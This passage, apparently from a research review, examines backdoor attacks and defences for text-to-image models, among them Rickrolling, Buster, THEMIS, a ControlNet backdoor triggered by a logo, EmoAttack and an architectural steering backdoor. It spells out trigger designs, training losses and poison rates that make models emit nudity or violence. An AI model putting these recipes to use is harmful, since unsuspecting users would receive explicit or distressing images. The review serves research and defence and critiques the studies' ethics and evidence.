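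Adding one backdoor took less than two minutes and required no pictures. BadDiffusion's attacker needs the target picture and TrojDiff's may need a collection, but this attacker only has to write a sentence. The diffusion network then illustrates that sentence as it would any other, so the attack can produce only what the generator is already able to draw. Struppek and colleagues note that a backdoor would fail if the developer had successfully filtered its target out of the generator's training data.

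"Rickrolling the Artist" describes a hypothetical attacker who publishes the altered encoder at a web address that resembles a trusted one. The trigger could then reach users' prompts through a tool that offers to improve their wording. An emoji, an acronym or an ordinary word can also serve as the trigger.

### Whole prompts and single attributes

A target prompt attack replaces the whole prompt with a fixed sentence chosen by the attacker, though the pictures still vary, as they would for any prompt. A target attribute attack only adds an attribute, so $y_t$ is the user's own caption with one word replaced by that attribute. Struppek and colleagues used this version to make pictures black and white and to add hats or glasses. With the word "male" as the trigger, they attached an attribute to men in general. They also made politicians' names produce pictures of other politicians and celebrities.

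The table gives the paper's main results for the target prompt attack. The accuracy column shows how often the encoder, paired with CLIP's image network, correctly identified the object in a photograph. The last column shows how similar the embeddings of triggered prompts are to the target's embedding, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction.

| Encoder | FID on clean prompts | Accuracy | Similarity to the target |
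|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.05 | 69.8% | 0.22 |
| Same training without the backdoor loss | 17.68 | 69.1% | 0.26 |
| One backdoor | 17.54 | 69.2% | 0.89 |
| One backdoor, without the utility loss | 155.49 | 2.2% | 0.99 |

The backdoored encoder was slightly worse than the original on clean prompts. But an encoder trained without the backdoor loss declined just as much, so the cause was probably the extra training, not the backdoor. An encoder trained without the utility loss became almost useless.

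One encoder could hold up to 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character. With more target prompt backdoors, triggered prompts matched their targets less closely and accuracy fell slightly, but the sample pictures still showed the intended subjects. Attribute backdoors remained stable. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search engine, and each trigger they tried brought up pictures close to its target. A backdoor in a shared encoder could therefore return existing photographs as well as generated images.

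One trigger character was usually enough to replace the whole scene, but sometimes parts of the user's request survived until more characters were changed. This was most likely when the trigger was in an additional keyword, such as a style label at the end. Attribute attacks sometimes failed on celebrities, whose appearance was harder to change. Tests with hats and moustaches therefore leave it uncertain whether an attacker could add a sexual attribute to pictures of a well-known person.

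All these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has one text encoder. *Tuning Just Enough* applies the same losses to Stable Diffusion 3, which has three. Replacing the whole prompt required altering all three encoders, while smaller changes to the picture required altering fewer. The attacker could make these changes with LoRA adapters containing less than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters, so the extra encoders are not much of an obstacle.

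A defender can also rewrite the prompt before it reaches the encoder. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) do this by describing a similar picture in quite different words, which often disrupts the trigger. They report that this works particularly well against attacks on text encoders and needs no access to the model's weights.

### Damage to prompts near the target

Average scores can hide harm to ordinary prompts that are close in meaning to the target. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, repeated the Rickrolling attack with black-and-white photography as the target attribute. After the attack, some trigger-free prompts that explicitly asked for a black-and-white photograph produced colour pictures.

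Chen and Zhu compared 120 black-and-white prompts with 120 that used neutral words such as "photo". The embeddings of the black-and-white prompts had shifted about nine times as far on average. In the worst cases, the match between picture and prompt fell by a third. Few captions in a general collection ask for black-and-white photographs, so these failures barely affect the collection's average score.

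The damage was much smaller when the target was a dog. The embeddings of dog-related prompts shifted only 1.5 times as far as those of unrelated prompts, and the pictures generated from dog-related prompts were not significantly worse on average. A backdoor with a nude target might spoil innocent requests for life drawings or classical statues, which would give a defender a clue. But Chen and Zhu didn't test such a target, and the difference between their two results makes the size of the effect hard to predict.

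### Harmless examples and public code

Struppek and colleagues warn that attackers could use their method to produce pornography, violence or propaganda, and that a single explicit picture may distress some viewers. They chose non-offensive examples for the paper. Their 35 standard target prompts include a white teapot, a parrot, a large knife and a soldier at war, but nothing sexual. The paper opens with a warning about offensive images, blurs explicit content and repeats the warning before an appendix page on nudity.

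"Rickrolling the Artist" comes with published code and the settings for every experiment. It argues that the benefit of informing the community outweighs the possible harm, because researchers and service providers can develop defences early. It also aims to persuade users to check where their models come from.

The blurring and the harmless examples protect readers but do little to restrict an attacker, because the published method accepts any target someone can describe in words. For the same reason, Rick Astley is a good stand-in for other subjects the diffusion network can already draw. Struppek and colleagues' work on blocking nudity shows that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw nude people when prompted. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) later used nudity itself as a target.

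### Mapping words for nudity to nothing

To block nudity, Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as the triggers and an empty string as the target attribute. The altered encoder then treats a prompt as though those words were missing, and the diffusion network draws the rest of the scene. The mechanism is still a backdoor, but the developer does not need to hide it and can announce which words it affects.

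The evidence consists of sample pictures made with and without the change. Struppek and colleagues don't report how many explicit pictures it prevented. They say its main limit is that a prompt can imply nudity without using any of the chosen words. For example, a request for someone taking a shower may still produce a nude picture.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Buster*, tried to solve this by using a prompt's meaning as the trigger. They built on the Rickrolling code and kept its two losses, but trained the encoder to map a varied set of sexual and otherwise harmful prompts to "A photo of a cute cat". They added pairs of similar prompts with opposite purposes, such as a request for a nude person and a request for a sign that prohibits nudity, so that the encoder would not react to single words.

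On sexual prompts written by real users, Buster removed 92.1% of the pictures that an NSFW classifier had flagged in the original model's output. The best competing method, which retrains the diffusion network, removed 88.6%, and Stable Diffusion's own safety filter removed 78.9%. Zhao and colleagues had trained Buster on other prompts from the same collection, and they acknowledge that the training and test prompts were very similar. On sexual prompts from a collection Buster had not been trained on, the removal rate fell to 87.9%. That figure is rough because the collection has only 33 prompts in each category.

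Zhao and colleagues also report a removal rate of 100% on prompts from the online forum 4chan. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all the competing methods' rates on the same test are multiples of one seventh, which suggests the original model had produced only seven pictures that counted.

A trigger based on meaning also does more damage to the encoder. Its accuracy at identifying objects fell from 69.8% to 64.9%, compared with a loss of less than one percentage point for a single Rickrolling backdoor. General picture quality hardly changed, with FID rising only from 17.04 to 17.86. The loss seems to be greater for prompts that resemble the blocked material, as Chen and Zhu's findings would suggest. On 4chan prompts that Zhao and colleagues had rewritten to remove the offensive meaning, the backdoor lowered the score for how well pictures matched the prompt from 19.5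 to 18.0, compared with a drop from 24.7 to 24.1 for everyday captions.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the research may expose readers to harmful content, but say its purpose is to make these systems safer. They obscured the explicit pictures in the paper.

### Removing a person's name

The three Rickrolling authors and a colleague also used the method to stop a model from linking people's names to their photographs. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) chose celebrities whom CLIP could identify and mapped their names to neutral words such as "human". CLIP could then no longer match any of the names to the right photographs, even with 64 names removed at once. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one percentage point.

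The change carried over to Stable Diffusion. When Hintersdorf and colleagues prompted it for the actor Adam Sandler, it produced much the same kind of picture as for "a person". They were concerned with privacy and didn't test sexual prompts, but a model that no longer connects a name with a face should be unable to depict that person in any scene from the name alone.

"Rickrolling the Artist" predicts that after one name for a person is blocked, other names will keep working, such as "Terminator" for Arnold Schwarzenegger. The method has a more serious limit against sexual deepfakes, because many victims were never famous enough for the model to learn their faces. Their abusers supply the likeness through an adapter or a photograph, which blocking a name in the text encoder doesn't prevent.

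### Blocking some uses of a shared concept

*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the block in the file that supplies the likeness. Textual inversion teaches a model a new subject, such as a building or a person, by training the embedding of an invented word on a few photographs, without changing the model itself. The file can be as small as 30 kilobytes, and people share or sell these files online. Anyone can then combine the invented word with other words, including "naked".

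Wu and colleagues wanted a creator to be able to share a subject while preventing particular uses of it. Safety training in the image model would not be enough, because a malicious user could choose a version without it. They therefore trained the embedding $v$ on two tasks:

$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y(v)))\rVert^2\right] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^{(i)}_t, t, c(y(v) \oplus y_i))\rVert^2\right]$$

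The first term is ordinary textual inversion. It applies the usual diffusion loss to $z_t$, a noisy picture of the subject, with a caption $y(v)$ that contains the invented word and is encoded by the text encoder $c$. The second term covers captions that also contain one of the $N$ forbidden words $y_i$. Here $z^{(i)}_t$ is a noisy version of an unrelated picture, such as a red teapot, so the model learns to draw that picture instead of the subject.

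In 2025 they presented an expanded version, *THEMIS*, at the NDSS security conference. One of its four test cases was sexually explicit pictures of a specific person. A hundred volunteers judged whether the pictures matched the forbidden request, and the protection rate was the share that did not. Protection rose from 8% to 100% with an older latent diffusion model, and from 47% to 97% with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stable Diffusion 2.1 probably started higher because its developers had filtered its training data.

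The measure is generous in that it counts a clothed person, or any other picture that doesn't match the request, as a success. The volunteers also disagreed about some of the pictures made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and many thought several protected outputs should have been blocked. Even so, the improvement over the unprotected embeddings is too large for these disagreements to explain.

The test raised an ethical problem that using stand-in targets usually avoids. To obtain the comparison figures, Wu and colleagues had to generate pictures with the unprotected embeddings and ask volunteers to judge them. The low protection rates imply that many of these pictures matched the sexual request. The researchers mixed in harmless pictures to disguise the study's purpose and covered the explicit parts of the examples they printed.

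The block survived most attempts to remove or avoid it. When Wu and colleagues altered the protected file, protection stayed above 90% in the main tests. It stayed at 89% or higher when the spelling of forbidden words was changed. After the image model was trained further on explicit pictures, protection was 96%, compared with 1% for an unprotected embedding. Some attacks produced the forbidden content, but the picture no longer resembled the protected subject. The printed examples show the Eiffel Tower on fire, so they are only indirect evidence about a person's face. Still, losing the likeness would remove much of the harm a deepfake does to the person depicted.

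In the test with sexual content on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the protection also reduced the similarity between ordinary pictures and the original subject from 0.85 to 0.80. An embedding often consists of only about a thousand numbers, so it has little room for a long list of forbidden words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee protection against every harmful request and the result depends heavily on the publisher's list.

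Their tests assume that the malicious user lacks the photographs or skill to make a new embedding. That assumption may be reasonable for a private subject, but not for anyone whose pictures are online. The method also needs a publisher who wants the restriction and has the original photographs. It could help a performer who releases an authorised likeness and wants to rule out sexual uses, but it doesn't protect a woman whose likeness a stranger has uploaded, because the stranger controls the training.

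## A ControlNet backdoor tested with an explicit image

Chou and colleagues used a cat to represent the inappropriate picture a real attacker might choose, but Lapid and Dubin (2025), of the company DeepKeep, used an explicit picture in *Losing Control*. They attacked ControlNet, an add-on that lets people guide Stable Diffusion with an image as well as a prompt. They call their target "NSFW" (not safe for work) and don't describe it further.

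### Guiding a generator with an outline

It is hard to describe an exact pose or layout in words. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced a way to give the generator a second input, which can be the outlines in a photograph, a depth map that records how far away each part of a scene is, or a stick figure in the desired pose. For example, a user can extract the outline of an existing portrait with standard software, and Stable Diffusion draws a new person who fits that outline.

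According to *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023), ControlNet locks Stable Diffusion's weights and trains a copy of its encoding blocks. The layers connecting the copy to the original start with weights of zero, so the add-on has no effect until training changes them. Because the main model stays unchanged, developers can share a ControlNet as a separate file, and a user who checked only the main model would miss a backdoor in the add-on. Lapid and Dubin counted more than 1,100 ControlNets on Hugging Face, where uploaders face little or no verification.

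### A logo tied to one picture

A developer normally trains a ControlNet on photographs paired with their outlines. Lapid and Dubin added a small number of poisoned pairs. For each one, they put DeepKeep's logo in the corner of a photograph and extracted the outline again, so that it included the logo. They then replaced each photograph with the same explicit picture.

The training objective stayed the same for clean and poisoned pairs:

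$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - \epsilon_\phi(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture in Stable Diffusion's compressed form, $c$ is the outline, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the locked model and $\epsilon_\phi$ is the ControlNet. To reduce this loss, the ControlNet learns from the clean pairs how outlines correspond to pictures, and from the poisoned pairs that an outline with the logo goes with the explicit picture, whatever else the outline shows. The trigger is in the user's image, so the prompt can be ordinary.

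Lapid and Dubin are inconsistent about how the attack would reach its victims. In their formal description, the attacker supplies some of the training data but takes no part in the training. Elsewhere, they assume that victims download a finished ControlNet. In their experiments, they also stopped training as soon as the backdoor worked on all 50 pictures in a validation set, which only someone controlling the training could do.

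The download route is more plausible, because a developer who looked at the data could easily find the poison. The same explicit picture appears at least ten times among about a thousand images, so a duplicate search would find it, and an NSFW classifier would probably flag every copy.

### Success rates

Lapid and Dubin took 1,000 training pictures from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, and another 1,000 from ImageNet. They trained ControlNets for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and tested them on 100 other pictures from the same collection.

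A triggered output counted as a success only if an NSFW classifier scored it above 0.7 and its CLIP similarity to a reference picture also exceeded 0.7. Lapid and Dubin added the similarity test so that other explicit pictures wouldn't count.

| Training pictures | Generator | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
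| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

The attack clearly works, and ten poisoned pairs were sometimes enough. Lapid and Dubin conclude that it succeeds over 90% of the time with as little as 1% poison, but only two of the four results at 1% are above 90%, and the lowest is 64%. They also describe success at 5% poison as near-perfect, although one of the four results is 74%.

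A higher poison rate increased the attack's success rate on average, but not in every case. On ImageNet with Stable Diffusion 1.5, success fell from 100% to 89% when the poison rate rose from 5% to 10%. On faces with Stable Diffusion 2, it fell from 98% to 74% and then rose to 92%.

With 100 test pictures, a result of 96% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 98%, so small differences in the table mean little. The two falls are too large to be explained by the choice of test pictures. The interval for 98% runs from about 93% to 99%, and the one for 74% from about 65% to 82%. These intervals don't cover variation between training runs, though. Lapid and Dubin report only one result for each setting, and another run at the same poison rate might have given quite a different figure.

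The 74% result is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's measurements. The triggered pictures in that setting had an average CLIP similarity of 0.61, although about three-quarters of them supposedly scored above 0.7. Both figures can be right only if the successes scored barely above 0.7 and the failures scored very low.

AAAI's *Shaping Responsible Synthetic Data in the Era of Foundation Models* lists a revised version of the study among the papers at a January 2026 workshop. Papernotes' *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*, a summary of that version, reports that Lapid and Dubin also attacked the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Success rose from only 8% on ImageNet and 11% on faces at 1% poison to 61% and 100% at 5%. Ten poisoned pairs were therefore far too few for this model. With poses instead of outlines on Stable Diffusion 1.5, success was 80%, 99% and 74% at 1%, 5% and 10%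 poison. Papernotes attributes the drops at 10% to overfitting, but that wouldn't explain why the result for faces fell at 5% and then recovered.

All these tests used small training sets. Zhang and colleagues count anything under 50,000 pictures as small, and Lapid and Dubin used 1,000. The results don't show whether an attacker would have to poison 1% of a much larger set or only a few dozen pairs.

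### How easily a user might notice

The logo filled a tenth of the picture's area, but Lapid and Dubin could make it faint. In photographs it was almost invisible at up to 30% of full strength and became progressively easier to see above about 50%. The average NSFW score had levelled off by 40% for three of the four combinations of model and dataset, so the trigger can be quite subtle in a photograph. In the extracted outline, however, the logo remained clear even at low strength.

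Users can also choose how strongly a ControlNet influences the picture. The backdoor had almost no effect when this setting was below about 0.4 out of 1. Above 0.5 it quickly became reliable, except on faces with Stable Diffusion 2. Lowering the setting would therefore disable the backdoor, but the picture would follow the outline less closely.

Lapid and Dubin say that pictures made without the trigger are indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned model, but their table of quality measurements doesn't include an unpoisoned model. The average CLIP similarity of clean outputs was lower at 10% poison than at 1% in all four combinations. The largest fall was from 0.69 to 0.61, on faces with Stable Diffusion 2. The backdoor may still be hard to notice in ordinary use, but these figures can't establish that without an unpoisoned model for comparison.

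### Whose body the output shows

The CelebA-HQ portraits show real people. If the trigger made the model undress the person in the portrait, the experiment produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent. If the trigger made the model replace the portrait with a fixed picture, the concern is about whoever appears in that picture rather than the celebrities.

Lapid and Dubin's description is ambiguous. They define the target as one fixed picture that should appear regardless of the prompt, but they also write that the backdoor transforms a portrait into the target "while preserving the global composition", which could mean some of the portrait remains. They also describe the reference picture in the similarity test once as the "original reference image" and once as the poison image.

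Their measurements suggest that the trigger produces a fixed picture. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, triggered outputs scored between 0.52 and 0.79 against their reference, while clean outputs scored 0.25 to 0.43 against theirs. The reference for triggered outputs was almost certainly the explicit target. If it were the portrait, an explicit picture would have to resemble it more closely than an ordinary portrait drawn from the same outline does, which is very unlikely.

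The output was not an exact copy, however. Even in the two settings where every test succeeded, the PSNR was only about 15 to 16 decibels, far below the 25 that Chu and colleagues treated as strong similarity. A typical pixel differed from the reference by about 40 brightness levels or more out of 255, so the pose or the outline of the face might have carried over from some portraits. Lapid and Dubin didn't check whether anyone could still recognise the celebrity.

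The model would most likely produce a rough version of one explicit picture instead of the portrait the user expected. This would be shocking, but training a model on a single fixed target doesn't teach it to make sexual images of whoever is in the user's photograph.

Lapid and Dubin don't say where the target picture came from, or whether it was a photograph, a drawing or a generated image, though one sentence would have been enough. They also don't mention consent from anyone shown in it or an ethics review. The success rates in the table work out to 1,088 successes in 1,200 tests, not counting pictures made during training and in the tests of trigger strength. If the target showed a real person, the study produced more than a thousand new explicit pictures based on that person's body. This would be less troubling if a performer had licensed the picture for such use, and would hardly matter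 if the person never existed.

### The argument for publishing

In their ethics statement, Lapid and Dubin acknowledge that attackers could adapt the method to make non-consensual imagery, but argue that full disclosure is necessary. Similar methods, including BadDiffusion, are already public, and they think determined attackers would eventually discover this one too. They argue that publication adds little harm because people already share so many ControlNets with minimal vetting. They expect the danger to grow as such systems move into high-stakes uses, and hope their warning will lead to better checks.

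The claim in *Losing Control* that similar methods were already public is stronger than its citations suggest. Pan, Dai and colleagues had already put backdoors into ControlNets and published their code in *Control ControlNet* (2024), which *Losing Control* doesn't cite. They posted their first version in July 2024, a year before *Losing Control*. They warned of violent and explicit material but used a cartoon bee, a dog and a hat as targets. With about 5% of the training data poisoned, their attack succeeded between 97% and 99% of the time.

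Their attack was more complicated, because it also altered the text encoder and worked best with triggers in both the prompt and the guiding image. With only one trigger, success fell to between 64% and 76% on a set of pixel art and to about 16% on cats. Lapid and Dubin showed that a logo in the guiding image could be enough, without changes to the text encoder. Someone else would plausibly have found this simplification soon, but the closer the method was to existing knowledge, the less defenders learned from another demonstration of it.

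Even if others would inevitably rediscover the attack, publishing it makes it available to them sooner. Whether that does more good than harm depends on what defenders can do with the warning. The 2025 paper tested no defence. The revised version proposes retraining the ControlNet on trusted data, which, according to Papernotes, cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 25% on faces but only from 100% to 93% on ImageNet.

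The lack of vetting means that attackers could already upload malicious ControlNets, but also that nobody would be likely to stop a reader who copied the method. It is therefore a poor reason to think publication does little harm, and a better reason to warn the sites. Chen and colleagues did so after testing their poisoned adapters, whereas Lapid and Dubin mention no notice to Hugging Face or any other site.

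All these arguments are about whether to publish the method. They would apply equally to a ControlNet that drew a cat, so they give no reason why the target had to be explicit. The ethics statement doesn't address the separate questions that an explicit picture raises about the person shown, the people who handle the images and the models left over afterwards.

### Whether the target had to be explicit

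A harmless picture would almost certainly have been enough for the main finding, since the training loss, like BadDiffusion's, does not depend on what a fixed target shows. The earlier ControlNet attack had also worked with harmless targets, including a specific picture of a hat. Lapid and Dubin could have shown that a logo in an outline can trigger a chosen picture by using a photograph of a teapot and measuring the output's similarity to it. The NSFW score added little, since any output close enough to a fixed explicit picture will also be explicit.

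An explicit target can answer some questions that a teapot can't, such as whether a developer can prevent this kind of backdoor by keeping explicit pictures out of the main model's training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had filtered its data this way, but on ImageNet the attack worked about as well on that model as on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This suggests that the filtering gave little protection once an attacker supplied an explicit picture directly, which is useful to know, though not surprising. Lapid and Dubin don't discuss it. Researchers could investigate much of the same question by removing a harmless subject, such as teapots, from a small model's training data and then trying to add it back through a ControlNet.

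Lapid and Dubin counted an output as a success only if an NSFW classifier scored it above 0.7. A service that ran the same classifier with the same threshold would therefore have blocked every successful picture, a reassuring result that they don't mention. To reach users of such a service, an attacker would need a target that the filter misses, and Lapid and Dubin didn't look for one.

The experiment also had no harmless target for comparison, so it can't show whether explicit content is easier or harder to implant than other content, or whether the weak result on faces had anything to do with the target. If Lapid and Dubin had trained the same ControlNets with both kinds of picture, the difference might have helped other researchers judge when a harmless picture is an adequate substitute.

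The explicit target also made the work harder to share. Papernotes reports that Lapid and Dubin withheld the poisoned models and triggers for safety reasons and released only sanitised scripts. That is a sensible precaution with models that produce explicit pictures, but it prevents other researchers from testing their detectors on those models. Rawat and colleagues could share their backdoored face generator because its hidden picture was a stop sign.

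## Violence and nudity as targets: EmoAttack and a 2026 architectural backdoor

Lapid and Dubin's backdoor produced a rough copy of one explicit picture. Two other attacks on text-to-image models produce new pictures in a target category, such as violence or nudity. EmoAttack, from 2024, retrains the model on violent or explicit pictures and uses an emotion as the trigger. The other, from July 2026, needs no training pictures because it changes the model's program and relies on what the model can already draw.

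### Sad words as a trigger

A model with EmoAttack's backdoor generates an ordinary dog when asked for a dog on the grass, but a violent or disturbing picture when asked for a sad or sorrowful dog.

The attack is difficult because people have many words for the same emotion. *EmoAttack* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2024) first tried DreamBooth, a standard method for teaching a model a new subject from a few photographs. A backdoor trained on "a sad dog" didn't respond to "a doleful dog". Training on several such phrases one after another fixed this, but the model then produced the disturbing pictures for neutral prompts too.

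Their solution was to represent an emotion as a cluster of sentences. ChatGPT wrote 100 sentences about, for example, a sad dog, and CLIP's text encoder turned each one into an embedding. The centre of the cluster roughly represents sadness. Wei and colleagues sampled points around this centre and used a small language model to turn them back into text. They trained the image model on these new sentences, and on the same sentences with the emotional words removed:

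$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \lVert \phi(\text{noisy } y,\, x) - y \rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} & \text{40\% of the time} \\ \lVert \phi(\text{noisy } n,\, x^*) - n \rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} & \text{60\% of the time} \end{cases}$$

Here $\phi$ is the model, $x$ is an emotional sentence, $x^*$ is its neutral version, $y$ is a target picture and $n$ is a normal picture. The first line trains the backdoor into the model, and the second preserves ordinary behaviour. The extra term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ keeps the pictures for a plain prompt, such as "a dog", close to those of the original model.

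### Seventy cases and four explicit tests

Wei and colleagues built a dataset of 70 cases, each pairing a set of target pictures with a trigger emotion. The cases cover 11 situations, most of which have an imagined victim. For example, war scenes are aimed at veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), self-harm at people prone to it, and pornography at teenagers and people addicted to it. The other situations are bullying, gore, desolation, injury, disaster, fear, weapons and death.

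Sometimes the target is unrelated to the prompt. In other cases the model keeps the user's scene but makes it violent, so a dog on the grass becomes a bloody dog on the grass. Wei and colleagues used only three to five pictures in each set and chose ones that look alike, preferably with dogs of the same colour, so the target is much narrower than "violence" in general.

For each case in the main comparison, Wei and colleagues generated 640 pictures and measured their CLIP similarity to the targets. Across the five sets that ignored the prompt, triggered pictures averaged 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the main rival method, an adapted version of the technique Wu and colleagues had designed to stop people from misusing a shared likeness. These averages are not success rates, and Wei and colleagues don't report what share of the triggered pictures were violent.

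They also ran four tests with pictures from a public collection of pornography, pornographic drawings, and nude or suggestive photographs. Average similarity fell to 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the rival. In the weakest test it was between 0.54 and 0.60, no better than some of the scores on the violent sets from another rival method that mostly failed. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the explicit pictures within each set being less alike. This is plausible, and it suggests that tests with near-identical dogs overstate how well the attack would work with varied pornography. They didn't test an equally varied set of harmless pictures, so the results don't show that explicit content is harder to implant.

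Wei and colleagues tested whether a user could remove the backdoor by retraining a model to draw normal pictures for "doleful". Other sad words still triggered it. When they retrained it on both "doleful" and "woeful", "sorrowful" also stopped working. They conclude that this method can hardly remove the backdoor completely, but since correcting two words disabled a third, a longer list might do much better.

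The EmoAttack paper also argues that a defender couldn't detect the attack by checking how well each picture matches its prompt, because the scores for triggered and normal pictures overlap. In one of the violent sets, however, the average score was 0.25 for neutral prompts and about 0.20 for emotional ones, a difference a defender could notice by comparing groups of pictures.

Newer detectors may not have been tested on this kind of trigger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests its detector on five attacks, all triggered by fixed words or characters. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also defines its trigger by meaning and reports that this makes the backdoor harder to detect.

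### Harm to an unsuspecting viewer

Wei and colleagues warn that their method could cause fear and distress and encourage self-harm, but they measured none of these effects. Their survey showed people pictures from three attacks, including violent ones, and collected 50 responses rating how natural the pictures looked, how well they matched the text and how violent they were. EmoAttack's pictures were rated the most violent. The paper doesn't mention how the researchers recruited or warned participants, or whether they excluded vulnerable people.

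Their examples of targeted attacks, such as bloody pictures for someone with a blood phobia, are only sample outputs. The examples meant to demonstrate the "therapeutic effects" of a backdoor that shows comforting pictures to depressed people or autistic children are also only sample outputs. Neither set involved patients.

Research on real violence gives the warning some support. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024) report in *It matters what you see* that, after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, six or more hours of media coverage a day in the first week predicted acute stress more strongly than having been at the scene. People who had often seen bloody images also had more post-traumatic symptoms six months later, even after adjustment for total coverage. In *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring*, Yamin, Lev-Ari and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between extensive media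 consumption and the risk of PTSD among Israelis not directly affected by the 7 October 2023 attacks.

These studies can't prove that the images caused the symptoms, since distressed people may also seek out more coverage. They also concern repeated exposure to coverage of real events, whereas a triggered backdoor might show someone one or two artificial pictures. Holman and colleagues report that people in one experiment rated gruesome pictures less negatively when told they were fake, though mainly among men. But Holman and colleagues also suggest that surprise may add to the distress, and a backdoor shows its images without warning.

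In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, Bünzli and Eppler (2026) found that realistic AI-generated pictures of disasters intensified emotional responses. Their three experiments involved 2,580 people. These responses are not the same as lasting harm, even when they are strong.

The closest evidence on vulnerable viewers concerns self-harm. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,294 people, 95% of whom had harmed themselves. Eighty-three percent had seen self-harm content they hadn't searched for. About a third said such content worsened their mood, and just over half said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. Among those with a history of self-harm, about three-quarters reported harming themselves more severely because of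 it. The participants were volunteers, mostly teenage girls and young women, so the percentages don't describe the public. They are still a good reason to take this part of Wei and colleagues' warning seriously.

EmoAttack responds to the words in a prompt rather than to the user's feelings. A cheerful illustrator might trigger it by asking for a sad dog, while a depressed person who asks for a bowl of fruit might not. It therefore doesn't reliably reach people when they are low, which is when an attack would be especially dangerous if its effect depends on mood. To reach traumatised veterans, an attacker would also have to identify them and get them to use the tampered model.

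### Nudity from innocent captions

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced backdoors that sit in a model's program instead of its training data. Retraining changes only the numbers a model has learned, so such a backdoor can survive even retraining from scratch.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues applied the idea to image generators in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. Their attack changes the text encoder's internal representation of the prompt:

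$$\tilde{h} = h + T(x)\,s$$

$h$ is the normal representation of prompt $x$, and $T(x)$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The fixed vector $s$ is a shift towards the attacker's chosen concept. For nudity, it is the difference between the average representation of prompts that mention nudity and that of similar prompts that don't, multiplied by a strength setting. When the trigger is present, adding $s$ shifts the representation sent to the diffusion network towards nudity but keeps much of the original scene. Otherwise, the added term is zero and the model behaves normally.

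Briglia and colleagues added a Cyrillic "o" to harmless prompts as the trigger. They used InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether each generated image contained nudity or violence. The table gives the share of "yes" answers with the trigger present. Some prompts were everyday captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. The others came from an earlier attack on image generators, after researchers had removed the harmful wording.

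| Model | Nudity, 10,481 everyday captions | Violence, same captions | Nudity, 463 cleaned attack prompts | Violence, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 19.3% | 27.0% | 68.0% | 78.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 46.9% | 52.4% | 71.9% | 87.5% |
| FLUX-1 | 90.5% | 91.4% | 95.7% | 99.6% |

Without the trigger, fewer than 1% of the images generated from everyday captions counted as nude or violent. The attack therefore works on all three models, though much less reliably on Stable Diffusion 2.1 when the prompt describes an ordinary scene.

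Briglia and colleagues suggest that the newer models are more susceptible because they have an additional, more expressive text encoder. But they set the strength to 8 for FLUX-1 and to 1 for the two Stable Diffusion models. At a strength of 1, 18.1% of FLUX-1's pictures for the cleaned attack prompts contained nudity, versus 68.0% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. By that comparison, FLUX-1 is more resistant, and its high rates in the table are due at least partly to the stronger setting.

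"Nudity" here also covers much more than pornography. Briglia and colleagues ran NudeNet, a body-part detector, on pictures FLUX-1 generated from the cleaned attack prompts. At the strength they chose, the trigger added only about one detection of exposed female genitals per hundred pictures. The yes-or-no question put to InstructBLIP can't distinguish a topless figure from an explicit sexual scene.

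### Whether the models' safeguards held

Briglia and colleagues' results are more informative about safeguards against nudity than an experiment with cats, because no developer tries to stop a model from drawing cats. Although Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data had been filtered, the trigger made the model draw nudity for many harmless prompts. Filtering had clearly not removed the ability, and the attacker didn't need to supply any explicit pictures to bring it out.

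It is less clear how much protection the filtering gave. The rate for nudity on everyday captions was low, but so was the rate for violence on the same model, so the filtering may not be the cause. Testing a harmless concept, such as hats, at the same strength would have helped to separate the effect of the filtering from a general weakness of the attack on this model.

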